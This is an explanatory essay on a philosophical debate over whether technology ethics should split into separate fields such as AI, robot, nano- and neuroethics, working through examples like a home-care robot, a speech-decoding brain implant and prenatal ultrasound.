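# Joan Llorca Albareda and Jon Rueda on ethical proliferation in technology ethics

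## Sætra and Danaher's case against a separate ethics for each technology

Technology ethics is the study of the moral questions that tools, machines and software raise. It is a branch of applied ethics, which deals with concrete moral questions in areas such as medicine, business or technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applied Ethics* opens with some typical examples: when abortion is permissible, what people owe to the global poor, and whether citizens of a democracy have a duty to participate in it. Normative ethics is the more general study of what makes any action right or wrong. Consequentialists, for instance, hold that this depends on the action's consequences.

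In recent decades technology ethics has split into smaller fields, many of them named after a single type of technology. AI ethics and robot ethics are two of these "sub-ethics". A short exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* concerns whether this "ethical proliferation" does any harm. Henrik Skaug Sætra, now at the University of Oslo, and John Danaher, of the University of Galway, began it with *To Each Technology Its Own Ethics* (2022), which argued that the splitting has gone too far. Joan Llorca Albareda and Jon Rueda of the University of Granada answered within months in a commentary, *Divide and Rule* (2023). They argue that the boundaries look clearer once one counts fields such as neuroethics, that applied ethics can combine general principles with norms particular to each area, and that a field of ethics doesn't need sharp boundaries. In August 2024 Júlia Pareto and Carme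 Torras replied to both pairs in a commentary that borrows the first article's title, *To each Technology Its Own Ethics*. They side with Sætra and Danaher, but for a different reason, which concerns the status of technology ethics as a discipline.

### The fields in question

Sætra and Danaher include nine fields in their map of technology ethics: engineering, computer, AI, robot, machine, information, data, digital and internet ethics. Someone new to the subject could easily think that several of these are the same. In *Big data ethics, machine ethics or information ethics*, Zuber, Kacianka and Gogoll (2022) tried to distinguish such fields for software developers, who find too many separate literatures when they look for moral guidance.

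Computer ethics is the oldest of the main fields of technology ethics. It covers the moral questions raised by the use of information technology, including how computing professionals should behave. Walter Maner, who coined the name, was teaching medical ethics when he noticed that the problems in his course became harder when computers were involved. Sætra and Danaher now treat computer ethics as an established field, but it too began as a new sub-ethics.

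Data ethics is narrower. It deals with the quality of data, the ways in which organisations process them, and the proper use of statistics.

AI ethics is harder to pin down. Zuber and colleagues include in it some old philosophical puzzles, such as whether a machine could be conscious or understand language, along with worries about discrimination, justice and control over data that arise from the learning algorithms now in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* instead treats AI systems first as objects, meaning tools that people make and use, and discusses privacy, manipulation, bias, employment and interaction with robots. It then treats them as subjects, which might themselves behave well or badly.

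That last topic is machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions or at least simulate them. A standard example is a self-driving car that must choose between two collisions.

Robot ethics covers the dangers robots pose, their use in settings such as hospitals and wars, and how designers can get them to act ethically, which is also the subject of machine ethics. Some writers use "robot ethics" only for the ethics of how people treat robots.

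These fields overlap. Privacy, for example, is a topic in computer ethics, data ethics and AI ethics. Zuber and colleagues point out that medical ethics, AI ethics and big data ethics are all relevant to a program that detects tumours.

### The three charges

Sætra and Danaher accept that every technology is ethically relevant, but they deny that each one needs its own ethics, because established and more general fields often cover its effects well enough. They also argue that the boundaries between the fields are currently unclear, and that researchers duplicate one another's work and risk overlooking more fundamental ethical insights.

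The definitions above partly support the charge about boundaries. Zuber and colleagues treat machine ethics as a neighbour of AI ethics that shares some of its questions, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes it a part of AI ethics. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) describes AI ethics as a field that has grown too suddenly to stabilise as a discipline with its own questions and methods. Its contributors come from philosophy, law, computer science and several other disciplines, and key concepts such as explainability or surveillance come and go quickly. This is decent evidence that the borders are blurred, but weaker evidence that the field should not exist, because a young field might look like this for a while and then settle. Zuber and colleagues had noticed the same muddle and mapped the fields for developers, without calling for fewer of them.

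Duplication is probably the more serious charge, since blurred boundaries would do little harm if researchers read across them. Sætra and Danaher complain that researchers don't, and so keep "reinventing the wheel". They argue that computer ethics already covers many of the issues that people now discuss as AI ethics. Other ethicists, some with no special interest in technology, have long studied privacy and surveillance, which people now treat as part of data ethics. Someone who thinks of a problem as AI ethics might search only that literature, miss a computer ethics paper from the 1990s, and repeat its work.

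There is some outside support for this charge. *A Hippocratic Oath for Mathematicians* brings together surveys of 22, 84 and 91 AI ethics guidelines and an inventory of 173 documents. The surveys found wide agreement on principles such as avoiding harm, justice, transparency and human dignity. Most of the ethical conclusions depend more on these principles, which would apply equally well to mathematics, than on anything specific to AI. Many of the guidelines therefore seem to duplicate one another. But the surveys support the charge only indirectly, because guidelines are not research and Sætra and Danaher do not object to separate guidelines for separate professions.

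Some practitioners share the complaint. In the interviews for *Integrating ethics in AI development*, some experts said that existing ethical frameworks in healthcare could initially be used for AI too, and one said that AI, seen abstractly, is "nothing different". A few thought that new protocols might focus on the technology and neglect what matters in care. Only some of the experts took this view, and their opinions don't show that the existing frameworks are adequate.

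The charge of neglect concerns the quality of the answers. Duplicated work wastes time but can still produce a sound answer. Sætra and Danaher also see a danger that people in the narrow fields will overlook "more fundamental ethical insights and truths" and reach worse answers. Suppose, to take an invented case, that someone studies a biased hiring program purely as a problem in AI ethics. They might spend years comparing statistical definitions of fairness without reading the older literature on what makes discrimination wrong. Sætra and Danaher's remedy is to take "the discipline of ethics seriously", and they start their article with an account of what ethics is. They present neglect only as a danger, which is a more modest claim than the ones they make about boundaries and duplication.

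### The hierarchy and the two principles

Sætra and Danaher arrange the fields in a hierarchy, with more general fields above more specific ones. The hierarchy is for developers, engineers, researchers and regulators who want to understand the ethical implications of a technology. Computer ethics ranks above AI ethics because it already covers many of the same issues. Robot ethics is lower and covers only the questions that arise when AI has a particular kind of body. Questions about the moral status of machines, or about AI in social roles generally, belong higher up.

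Sætra and Danaher pair the hierarchy with two principles for deciding where a piece of ethical analysis belongs. The principles are meant to steer more research towards the higher levels, while leaving room for the lower ones, so that researchers draw on existing knowledge. The example of robot ethics suggests a rough procedure. A researcher starts with a question about robots and asks whether it would still arise if the AI had no body. If it would, the researcher moves the question up a level, to AI, and asks whether it would also arise with ordinary software. The researcher stops when removing the technology's special feature makes the question go away.

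Duplication is hard to avoid in a field named after a technology, partly because each technology inherits the moral problems of the broader categories it belongs to. Zuber and colleagues propose a ranking with micro, meso and macro levels, in which each lower level is a subset of the one above. Technologies nest in much the same way, since AI systems are a kind of computer system and robots that run on AI are a kind of AI system. Any problem for computer systems in general is also a problem for robots, so a robot ethicist who tries to cover everything that matters morally about robots has to cover privacy, bias and responsibility again. Sætra and Danaher want robot ethicists to set aside these inherited problems and work on the rest.

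*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts a problem as one for AI ethics only if we do not readily know the right thing to do. This is a test of difficulty, whereas Sætra and Danaher care about where a question properly belongs. A question can be difficult without belonging specifically to AI ethics. For example, how much monitoring an employer may do could be a hard and unsettled question, and so pass the test of difficulty when the monitoring software uses AI, but the same question would arise with any camera.

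### An example: the home-care robot

Suppose a woman of 84 lives alone with a care robot that lifts her out of bed, reminds her to take her pills, chats with her and sends video to a nurse. The sorting below illustrates how the hierarchy might work, but Sætra and Danaher do not carry it out themselves.

| Question | Level | Would it arise without a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Who may watch and keep the video from her bedroom? | Computer ethics | Yes, with any camera in the home |
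| How safe must the machine be, and who answers for an injury? | Mostly engineering and computer ethics | Mostly |
| Could anyone wrong the robot itself? | AI ethics | Yes, with a chatbot |
| How does it affect her to have a machine in the room that touches and lifts her? | Robot ethics | No |

Privacy is the easy case for Sætra and Danaher's argument. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns*, which deals with smart homes for frail older adults, cites a list of twelve values that the human-computer interaction researchers Friedman and Kahn consider important in computer ethics, including privacy. Sensors in a smart home's walls can record its occupant, but the question of who sees the recordings is much the same as in computer ethics.

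Safety raises several questions that belong to different fields. A robot could drop the person it is lifting, but so could an ordinary mechanical hoist, so that risk falls under engineering ethics. A pill reminder that fails because of a software fault belongs to computer ethics. Robot ethics seems to be left with the case of a machine that decides for itself how to move next to a fragile person, because that problem requires both the AI and the machine's physical body.

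The question of the robot's moral status is harder to place than it looks in the table. Sætra and Danaher place such questions above robot ethics, which seems right if moral status depends on a property such as consciousness, because a chatbot could have that property too. But *Social Robots and Society* describes another view, on which moral status depends on how people relate to robots when they interact with them. On that view, it may well matter that the woman can touch the robot and that it turns its head when she speaks, and part of the question would belong to robot ethics after all. So one can't always sort the questions before answering them, because where a question belongs may depend on the answer.

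Not every question that seems to arise from a robot's physical presence belongs to robot ethics. If the woman grows attached to the robot because it talks to her, a voice from a loudspeaker might have had the same effect, so the question belongs to the broader ethics of social AI. Robot ethics covers what the body adds, such as being lifted by a machine or having one stand in the bedroom at night.

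### What Sætra and Danaher leave standing

Sætra and Danaher oppose "an exaggerated proliferation of tech ethics", but they say that there are valid arguments for having different types of applied ethics. The title of their article might suggest that they want a single technology ethics with no divisions, a reading they anticipated and rejected. On their scheme, work in the lower-level fields would be "both valid and highly important" because it would stick to issues exclusive to each field. In the example, robot ethicists would still have to study how being lifted by a machine affects a person.

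Sætra and Danaher also separate research from professional practice. They write that anyone can draw up specific guidelines for AI professionals using insights from computer ethics, because "the domains of ethics and the needs of practitioners are not the same". The company that makes the care robot could give its engineers one handbook covering everything from video storage to lifting, even though the research behind it comes from several levels of the hierarchy. This answers the practical objection that engineers don't have time to read four bodies of research.

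These concessions make the position easier to defend but make it less clear how much it rules out. Whether proliferation is exaggerated now depends on how many moral questions are exclusive to one technology. If only a handful are, most of the nine fields have very little research left to do. If many are, the fields have plenty of work, and the only remaining complaint is that researchers don't read each other. The answer may also depend on which fields one looks at. Most of Sætra and Danaher's nine are about computing, where one would expect the technologies to have much in common.

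## Whether the fields can be told apart

Llorca Albareda and Rueda trace the unclear boundaries to the fields that Sætra and Danaher chose to look at. The reply has roughly four steps:

1. The evidence for blurred boundaries comes from nine fields, mostly about computing.
2. Technology ethics also includes nanoethics, genethics and neuroethics, which are missing from the map.
3. The technologies in these missing fields are so distinctive that it is fairly easy to tell the fields apart, both from one another and from the nine.
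4. So new fields don't blur boundaries just by being new. Boundaries blur when new fields are too close to existing ones.

### The missing fields

Nanoethics deals with nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Materials can behave differently at this size, which makes them useful but also raises the worry that some of the particles are toxic. Genethics covers genetic technologies, including possible future ways of enhancing people by changing their genes. Neuroethics covers brain research and its uses. *Neuroethics* quotes the journalist William Safire, who described the field in 2002 as the study of the ethical, legal and social questions that arise when discoveries about the brain affect medicine, the law and public policy.

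Llorca Albareda and Rueda say that leaving these fields out is "a kind of selection bias". A linguist who compared only Spanish, Portuguese and Galician might conclude that languages have no clear boundaries between them, and would miss how easy it is to tell these three from Basque.

This would be a strong objection if Sætra and Danaher had claimed that every new field makes the fields harder to tell apart, but it isn't entirely clear that they do. In their abstract they object to the proliferation of tech ethics in general, though all the fields they name come from computing and robotics. If they object only to those fields, clear cases from elsewhere don't count against them. Llorca Albareda and Rueda also accept that the cases on the original map have some demarcation problems.

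Widening the sample from nine fields to twelve raises the number of pairs that someone might confuse from 36 to 66. Even if all 30 new pairs are easy to tell apart, the original 36 are as hard to tell apart as before. For example, the existence of neuroethics doesn't help a robot ethicist decide whether a question belongs to machine ethics.

The wider sample gives some support to step 4, the diagnosis that closeness between fields causes the trouble. But closeness and proliferation are hard to separate in practice, because every new field about computing adds to the number of closely related fields. Sætra and Danaher could accept the diagnosis and still keep most of their complaint by limiting it to computing.

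### The dispute over nanoethics

Step 3 needs more support than Llorca Albareda and Rueda give it. They say that the technologies have "sufficiently distinct particularities to merit a separate study", and that people have studied them separately for decades. The technologies do differ, but ethicists who study different technologies can still ask the same moral questions, and that overlap is a large part of what worries Sætra and Danaher. Nanoethics is an awkward example because ethicists spent much of the 2000s arguing about whether it was a proper field.

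In *What's So Special about Nanotechnology and Nanoethics?*, Lin and Allhoff (2006) defended nanoethics against two criticisms. The first was that nanotechnology is not a real category, only a mixture of chemistry, physics and engineering. The second was that nanoethics raises no new issues and just revisits familiar ones such as privacy. According to Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, one argument for the field was that the environmental, health and safety issues of nanomaterials need dedicated attention.

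Rehmann-Sutter and Scully (2010) argued in *Which Ethics for (of) the Nanotechnologies?* that the novelty of an issue is a poor indicator of its relevance or urgency, and that old questions can be good questions. Shelley-Egan and De Jong count them among the opponents of a separate nanoethics, but the argument about novelty weakens the case of critics who dismiss the field for having no new issues, as well as that of supporters who use new issues to justify it. *The Newness of Nanoethics and the Consequentialist Bias* finds no good reason to think that nanotechnology raises any new ethical problem, but still defends nanoethics as a new field because nanotechnology will make people rethink their relationship to the external world.

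Other defences were weaker. According to *Nanoethics: In Search of Legitimation*, Grunwald found supporters arguing that there must be something to study because so much money had gone into nanoethical issues. Supporters also argued that nanotechnology grew out of several converging sciences, so nanoethics could grow out of several converging branches of ethics. That may describe nanoethics fairly, but a field assembled from parts of its neighbours is unlikely to have the clear borders that step 3 requires.

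Even the subject matter of nanoethics is hard to define. Nurock (2010), in *Nanoethics*, notes that the word has no clear-cut definition, and The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* criticizes the use of the prefix "nano" for products that have nothing to do with nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip, whose work Shelley-Egan and De Jong discuss, urged ethicists to look at particular nanotechnologies, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller computer chips raise different questions. Lewenstein (2005), in *What Counts as a ‘Social and Ethical Issue’ in Nanotechnology?*, surveyed a typical list of issues, including privacy, safety and media hype, and suggested that they share a concern with fairness, justice, equity and especially power. Those are concerns of ethics in general, which is roughly what Sætra and Danaher would predict.

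### The dispute over neuroethics

Neuroethics is a better example for Llorca Albareda and Rueda. Questions about how to treat people with neurological and mental illness are as old as medicine. But according to *Neuroethics 1995–2012*, scientists and philosophers saw a need for a separate field only when neuroscience became a leading science and gained new tools for investigating and controlling the brain. Historians of the field usually start with a series of conferences in the UK and the US, above all "Neuroethics: Mapping the Field", held in San Francisco in May 2002.

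A large literature soon appeared on whether neuroethics was new and whether it was a discipline in its own right. Llorca Albareda and Rueda cite titles such as "Neuroethics, new ethics?" from 2005 and "Neuroethics: A new way of doing ethics" from 2011. They think the field has since earned its independence, and that its early debates could help people judge whether newer fields deserve independence too.

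The field's survival shows that researchers find it useful, but it is weak evidence that its borders are clear, because conferences, journals and funding can also keep a field going. Nanoethics had all three, and Llorca Albareda and Rueda call it "apparently old-fashioned".

A better reason to treat neuroethics as distinct would be a moral question that arises only because of the brain. *A four-part working bibliography of neuroethics* considers a possible example, the "hard problem" of how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience, to which many questions in the field are arguably tied. It concludes only that this "perhaps" makes neuroethics somewhat different, because ethicists who work on genetics and nanoscience face similar uncertainties. It also classes neuroethics as a sub-field of bioethics. So neuroethics might be easy to distinguish from AI ethics but still hard to distinguish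 from older fields of medical ethics.

*Neuroethics* also contrasts genethicists, who warn of dangers and favour regulation, with neuroethicists, who insist on a right to investigate. But this is a difference in attitude, which could change, and it wouldn't show which field a new question belongs to.

### Computer ethics and AI ethics

Some fields of technology ethics are easy to tell apart, but that does not settle how blurred the boundaries are between the computing fields. Stahl (2021), in *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, compared two of these fields by reviewing their literatures. Computer ethics took shape in the 1980s, while AI ethics became highly visible only in the mid-2010s. They share many topics, including privacy, data protection and security. In 1985 the editor of a special issue on computer ethics wrote that the central issue would be the replacement of humans by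 computers, particularly in tasks that require judgment, a claim that could also introduce a collection on AI ethics today.

Stahl found larger differences in how people work on these topics. Computer ethicists relied heavily on established moral theories about duties, consequences and character, while AI ethicists tend to use lists of principles, the dominant approach in biomedical ethics. AI ethicists also pay more attention to the law and have had far more influence on policy, whereas computer ethicists put more hope in making computing a proper profession. Software ownership, once a major topic, is now less prominent, and AI ethicists worry about machine-learning systems whose workings are opaque.

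Stahl concludes that drawing a line between the two fields is legitimate, but calls the line fuzzy and denies any categorical difference. A librarian could probably use these differences to sort most published papers, but they would be much less useful to an ethicist with a new question about privacy, because they mainly describe two communities of researchers and their habits. The concession about the computing fields therefore seems right. Health researchers encounter the same difficulty from outside. *Proactive and Ongoing Analysis and Management of Ethical Concerns* describes a subject with no dominant approach, in which similar issues come up under names such as computer ethics, AI ethics and machine ethics.

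The history of computer ethics also suggests that a clear boundary can fade. In the early 1980s people knew what a computer was. Once phones, cars and washing machines contained computers, the label covered too much to be useful, and in 2008 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy renamed its entry on computer ethics "Computer and Information Ethics". Stahl thinks the same is likely to happen to the term "AI", or already has. Any field named after a technology runs this risk, because a successful technology spreads into the objects that other fields study.

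### A brain implant that uses machine learning

AI has spread into neurotechnology, among other fields. Suppose a man has lost his speech after a stroke, and surgeons implant electrodes in his brain. A machine-learning program, trained on recordings from him and other patients, turns the signals into spoken sentences. The implant is both a neurotechnology and an AI system.

Some of the questions it raises are easy to assign to a field. The risk of the surgery belongs to medical ethics. If the program works badly for speakers of a minority dialect because few of them were in the training data, that is a kind of bias familiar from AI ethics. It seems to be a question for neuroethics whether the device may pick up words that the man has thought but not decided to say, since a keyboard cannot detect such words.

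Other questions are hard to assign to one field, such as whether the man has consented if a doctor proposes an operation and the loudspeaker says "I agree". The program may have decoded his signals correctly or filled a gap with a likely phrase, and nobody can easily tell which.

One can apply the procedure from the care robot case, removing each technology in turn to see whether the problem remains. Without the brain signals, the man would have something like predictive text on a phone, and he could delete a wrong phrase before anyone read it. Without the machine learning, he might have an implant that operates a yes-or-no switch, which could still make errors but wouldn't compose sentences for him. Either change makes the problem much smaller, so the question seems to belong to AI ethics and neuroethics together.

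This is a difficulty for Llorca Albareda and Rueda, who present neuroethics as a field with sharper boundaries. They could fairly reply that an overlap at the edge doesn't make two fields indistinguishable, and that plenty of neuroethics, such as the ethics of drugs that alter mood, has little to do with AI. But the overlap will grow if more neurotechnologies come to depend on machine learning. (Whether an overlap does any harm is a separate matter.)

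The implant is also difficult to place in Sætra and Danaher's hierarchy, which works well for robots, AI and computers because they nest neatly. The implant is both a computer system and a medical device, and neither is a kind of the other, so a researcher who wants to move a question up a level has two levels to choose from.

One could invent a field that fits the case better. *The Failure of the Uniqueness Approach* discusses sensors small enough to put inside a single cell. Larger sensors already raised ethical issues in surveillance and patient monitoring, without nanotechnology. So if a field may claim only the issues unique to its technology, these issues seem to belong to a "sensorethics" and not to nanoethics. By the same reasoning, the implant might call for a "decoder ethics". That would suit the man's case quite well, but it would add another field to distinguish from AI ethics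 and neuroethics.

### Methods that travel between fields

Another reason Llorca Albareda and Rueda give for adding the missing fields to the map is that leaving them out could suggest that biotechnologies are a matter for bioethics alone. They think debates about biotechnology gain from the methods of technology ethics.

Their main example is genetic enhancement, where most of the technology doesn't exist yet and ethicists need some way to think about its future effects. Llorca Albareda and Rueda cite Brey's *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), among others. Brey proposes studying a technology while it is still in development or just being introduced, by anticipating the devices, uses and social consequences that might follow. The main obstacle is uncertainty, which Brey wants to overcome with sound forecasting methods.

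A criticism of one field can also apply to another. In 2007 Nordmann argued that speculative nanoethics wastes effort that ethicists could spend on developments already under way. Llorca Albareda and Rueda point out that the same criticism applies to genethics debates about emerging genetic technologies, so there is "no need to constantly reinvent the wheel". Sætra and Danaher use the same image when arguing against proliferation.

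These examples support a shared general level at least as well as they support separate fields. Brey's article appeared in the journal *NanoEthics*, but its method is useful in genetics because it is for emerging technologies in general. Nordmann's criticism is better evidence for narrow fields, because it came from looking closely at what nanoethicists were doing. But it applies to genetics only because speculation is a temptation with any new technology. Shelley-Egan and De Jong similarly say that nanoethics raised questions that apply to new and emerging technologies more generally.

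Some researchers already work at that level. TechEthos' *Enhancement of ethical frameworks and outline of detailed ethics framework* (2023) comes from an EU project that covered climate engineering, extended reality and neurotechnologies together, and aimed to build ethical values into all of them from the start of design. Methods may also pass between technology ethics and bioethics in both directions. *Non-empirical methods for ethics research on digital technologies* finds it plausible that technology ethics has influenced bioethics research, just as medical ethics has influenced digital ethics.

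None of this shows that we should abandon the separate fields. Biology and economics are distinct fields even though both use statistics, and an ethicist who forecasts the effects of gene editing has to know enough genetics to recognise an implausible forecast. But Llorca Albareda and Rueda need the fields to be different enough to have clear borders and similar enough to share methods and criticisms. Both can be true if the technologies differ but often raise similar moral problems, which is close to what Sætra and Danaher believe.

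## Whether a type of technology needs moral analysis of its own

Technologies that raise mostly similar problems could still deserve separate fields if each also raised some questions that general ethics can't answer alone. Llorca Albareda and Rueda's second argument is based on this idea. According to them, Sætra and Danaher find most sub-ethics unnecessary only because they understand applied ethics too narrowly.

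### Three views of applied ethics

Llorca Albareda and Rueda borrow a classification from the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who in 2003 described three views of where the norms of applied ethics come from. Suppose a care home has a robot that chats with residents, and a woman with dementia asks it when her husband, who died six years ago, is coming to visit. The designers have to decide what the robot should answer.

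Externalists hold that applied ethics consists of applying general philosophical principles to particular cases. They might start from a duty not to deceive people and a duty not to cause pointless suffering, decide which matters more in this case, and derive the answer. Dementia and robots would affect the answer only through facts such as how upset the woman would be and whether she would remember the conversation.

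Internalists hold that the norms come from the practices and ways of life of a particular sphere of activity and can't be deduced from a higher level. They would ask how good dementia carers handle the question. Some carers ask the woman to talk about her husband, without correcting her or lying to her, because they have learned that she grieves again each time someone tells her he is dead. For an internalist, this skilled habit is itself the norm and needs no general theory behind it.

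A mixed model combines the two. The designers could keep a general presumption against deception and rely on the carers' experience to decide what kindness requires. Their rule might let the robot steer the conversation towards the husband but not say that he is on his way.

Both pure views have well-known problems. *Technology Development as a Normative Practice* lists complaints about the usual kind of applied ethics, including that it concentrates on dilemmas and ignores specific social contexts. The paper also cites Glas, who objects to reducing moral deliberation to applying general rules. Internalists, meanwhile, find it hard to explain how a whole practice can go wrong. For example, doctors once routinely hid cancer diagnoses from their patients, and the obvious criticism of this appeals to a general idea about respecting people.

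A mixed model avoids these problems but needs an account of what happens when the two sources of norms conflict. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) describes a long disagreement about this in fields such as law, medicine and translation. On a common view, professional ethics depends on general ethics but usually prevails when they conflict. Others think there should be no gap between the two, because professional ethics should derive from the same concerns that govern ordinary life. Llorca Albareda and Rueda do not say which kind of mixed model they favour.

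### What shared problems show

According to Llorca Albareda and Rueda, Sætra and Danaher argue that because the fields duplicate one another, researchers could handle the shared issues at a general level, so most of the fields are unnecessary.

Llorca Albareda and Rueda find two gaps in this inference. First, a field may work badly for reasons its members could fix, such as never talking to people in neighbouring fields, so working badly doesn't show that it shouldn't exist. Second, shared problems show only that the fields take much of their content from general ethics. This rules out pure internalism, but a field could still borrow its privacy principles from general ethics and have further content of its own.

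The argument is valid, since much of robot ethics can be shared with other fields without all of it being shared. Llorca Albareda and Rueda may even concede too much, because shared problems don't clearly rule out pure internalism either. Similar norms can develop separately in two practices rather than derive from a common principle. For example, doctors keep confidences so that patients will speak frankly, while journalists keep them so that sources will come forward.

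But the argument shows only that a sub-ethics could have content of its own. To show that a particular technology has such content, Llorca Albareda and Rueda turn to the philosophy of technology.

### Ultrasound and the empirical turn

Earlier philosophers often treated technology as a single abstract force that determines how people live. Their successors began to study particular artifacts instead, a shift known as the empirical turn. A central idea in this work is technological mediation, the way an artifact shapes what its users perceive and how they are inclined to act. Citing the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, among others, Llorca Albareda and Rueda argue that each type of technology mediates differently, "so each of them deserves a particular analysis".

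One of Verbeek's best-known examples, which the commentary does not discuss, is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The screen shows the fetus enlarged and apart from the woman's body, which encourages people to see it as a separate individual. The scan can also reveal signs of conditions such as Down's syndrome. The fetus then becomes a possible patient, and the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Parents who refuse the scan are also making a choice that earlier generations did not have to make.

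This is good evidence that a device can help to create a moral problem, but it is less clear that ultrasound needs a moral analysis of its own. As in the care robot case, one can ask what would remain without the scan. The burden of choosing would remain, because a blood test can also indicate a raised chance of Down's syndrome, so that burden seems to belong to the ethics of prenatal testing in general. But a blood test doesn't show the parents a face, and the effect of the picture on how they think about the fetus does seem specific to imaging. An ethicist who never looked closely at the device could easily miss that effect.

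Sætra and Danaher don't deny that technologies have such effects. In 2023 they published a classification of the ways technology changes morality, including through people's decisions, relationships and perceptions. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, call it a useful systematization and add a role for changes in concepts. So Rueda seems to agree with Sætra and Danaher, whom he had criticised, that mediation matters. Their classification applies to technologies of all kinds, which suggests that researchers can study at least part of mediation at a general level.

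A bigger difficulty is that facts about mediation do not by themselves establish norms. If a scan makes parents see the fetus as a person, someone still has to judge whether that is good. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* makes a related complaint that Verbeek and the sociologist Bruno Latour ultimately "equate technical mediation with ethics", although people also expect ethics to address the impact of technology. An externalist could accept all of Verbeek's findings about ultrasound as new facts and apply old principles of informed consent to them.

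*Ethics of Blockchain Technologies* (2025) follows the same pattern. It denies that technology ethics is a simple top-down application of ready-made theories. Yet if the main concern in a case is fairness, it advises analysing the details within a suitable ethical framework for fairness, which means applying a general norm to details specific to blockchain. The empirical turn therefore gives good support to close study of artifacts but rather weak support to the internalist half of a mixed model.

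### How much disagreement is left

Llorca Albareda and Rueda base their reading of Sætra and Danaher largely on two quotations. Sætra and Danaher write that applied ethics "often entails the systematization of what someone has discovered through philosophical analysis", and that writers in the philosophy and ethics of technology have already dealt expertly with much of what people now label AI ethics.

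Sætra and Danaher seem to lean towards externalism, but neither quotation commits them to a pure form of it. The word "often" leaves room for applied ethics that works differently, and the other remark is about who has already done the work. In their abstract, too, they say only that higher-level fields "often" cover the effects of specific technologies well enough. They lean towards externalism because their hierarchy has researchers look to more general ethics for insight, whereas an internalist would want researchers to look to the people who do the work.

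Llorca Albareda and Rueda come closest to Sætra and Danaher when they add a condition to their own proposal. They want ethicists to study the particularities of each type of artifact, but "well purged of problems that can be dealt with at a general level". Sætra and Danaher's two principles have a very similar purpose. With ultrasound, both pairs would presumably treat consent and the privacy of medical records as general problems and let a narrower field study the effect of the picture.

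The remaining disagreement is partly about how much technology-specific analysis would be left once the unnecessary work is removed. Llorca Albareda and Rueda expect a good deal to remain, because they think general approaches "cannot cover the whole ethical analysis". Sætra and Danaher expect less. The commentary doesn't try to settle this by going through a field and counting what is left.

They also differ over where to begin. Sætra and Danaher would have researchers check the general level first, while Llorca Albareda and Rueda think technology ethics should start from particular artifacts. The starting point could affect which problems researchers notice, even if both pairs would sort a finished list of problems in the same way. Someone who starts at the general level might treat ultrasound as a matter of informed consent and never ask how the screen affects the people watching it.

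### Pareto and Torras on the status of technology ethics

Pareto and Torras think that both pairs leave the matter unsolved "from a discipline point of view". Removing all the overlap between fields would still leave open whether a type of technology is the right sort of thing to have an ethics, and they want to settle that first. They hold that technology ethics is a "subsidiary applied ethics", and that this status makes a separate ethics for each technology inappropriate.

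The idea has a background in Pareto's doctoral thesis, *Ètica de les tecnologies*, which examines why technology requires ethics at all, what kind it requires, and what status the resulting field has. The thesis traces the shortcomings of current writing on social robots to confusion about these questions.

*Ethics for social robotics* (Pareto Boada, Román Maestre and Torras 2022), which predates the exchange, suggests how the reasoning goes. It argues that a technology's end is external to it, because the technology is meant to serve some other activity. Ethicists should therefore think about a robot primarily in light of that activity's goals and values. A robot that talks to people at a hotel reception raises different conflicts of value from one that keeps a lonely patient company, even if the two machines are identical.

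This leads easily to the 2024 conclusion, though that step is an inference from the earlier paper. Medicine aims at health and education at learning, so each has a purpose from which an ethics can start. A robot has only the purposes that people bring to it from such activities. Technology ethics would then be subsidiary, in that it assists the ethics of medicine, education and so on. Even if robots were distinctive, an "ethics of robots" would have no purpose of its own to start from.

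If this argument is right, it is a more direct reply to Llorca Albareda and Rueda than the complaint about overlap. Even if they showed that every type of technology mediates experience in its own way, it wouldn't follow that each type needs its own ethics. But the argument also creates a problem for Sætra and Danaher, whom it is meant to support. Computers have no more purpose of their own than robots do, so the argument seems to count against computer ethics too, which ranks high in their hierarchy. On this view, a moral question belongs with a practice, and moving it from robots up to computers would bring it no closer to that practice.

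The obvious objection is that technologies do more than serve existing purposes. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024) make this point in *Social Assistive Robotics*, published a month before the reply, where they argue that technology also shapes the conditions and structures in which people live. They mention the bridges that Robert Moses built over the Long Island parkways, which by a famous (and disputed) account kept poorer people and racial minorities away from Jones Beach. For care robots, they ask who makes the decisions, who benefits, and whether democratic control is possible when large companies develop them.

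Nurses and doctors can't answer these questions just by consulting the aims of care. But the questions don't obviously call for a robot ethics either, since Pareto and Coeckelbergh take their main tools from political philosophy. One is freedom as non-domination, on which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. Pareto also thinks care itself is political, and in an interview with the la Caixa Foundation (2024) described it as involving power relations and responsibilities that citizens have to share out. So a subsidiary technology ethics need not treat technology as neutral, although it has to draw on more than the norms of one profession.

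Pareto and Torras end with guidelines for practice. Their earlier work gives an idea of what this approach asks of developers of care robots. Pareto Boada and colleagues recommend starting from what care is, questioning the ends a robot serves as well as the means, and considering justice in society as well as the user's well-being. *Prolegomena to an ethics for social robotics* similarly recommends asking what robots are for and whose interests they serve before examining what they do.

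### Fields for practices or fields for artifacts

Internalism fits this approach better than it fits fields named after artifacts. If norms grow out of shared practices, one should look for them where people have long worked together and learned from their mistakes. In the dementia case, the internalist's advice came from carers, had nothing to do with robots, and would have been the same for a new member of staff. A mixed model that takes its specific norms from practices seems to support nursing ethics more than it supports robot ethics.

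In *Technology as uncharted territory*, Mussgnug (2025) argues in detail that moral analysis should start from the context of use. Mussgnug is concerned that people tend to treat AI as new moral ground, and so write new norms and overlook existing ones. The argument builds on contextual integrity, an idea Helen Nissenbaum developed for privacy. She holds that each social context has its own norms about who may pass on what information, and that a technology that breaks them deserves scrutiny.

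Some companies that offer mental health chatbots share what users tell them for targeted advertising. Therapists already have strict norms of confidentiality, and people who confide in a therapy app expect something similar, so new privacy principles for chatbots may not be needed. Mussgnug finds the same problem in attempts to estimate poverty from satellite and mobile phone data, where machine-learning practitioners commonly neglect the standards that specialists in poverty measurement have for testing their measures and explaining their limits.

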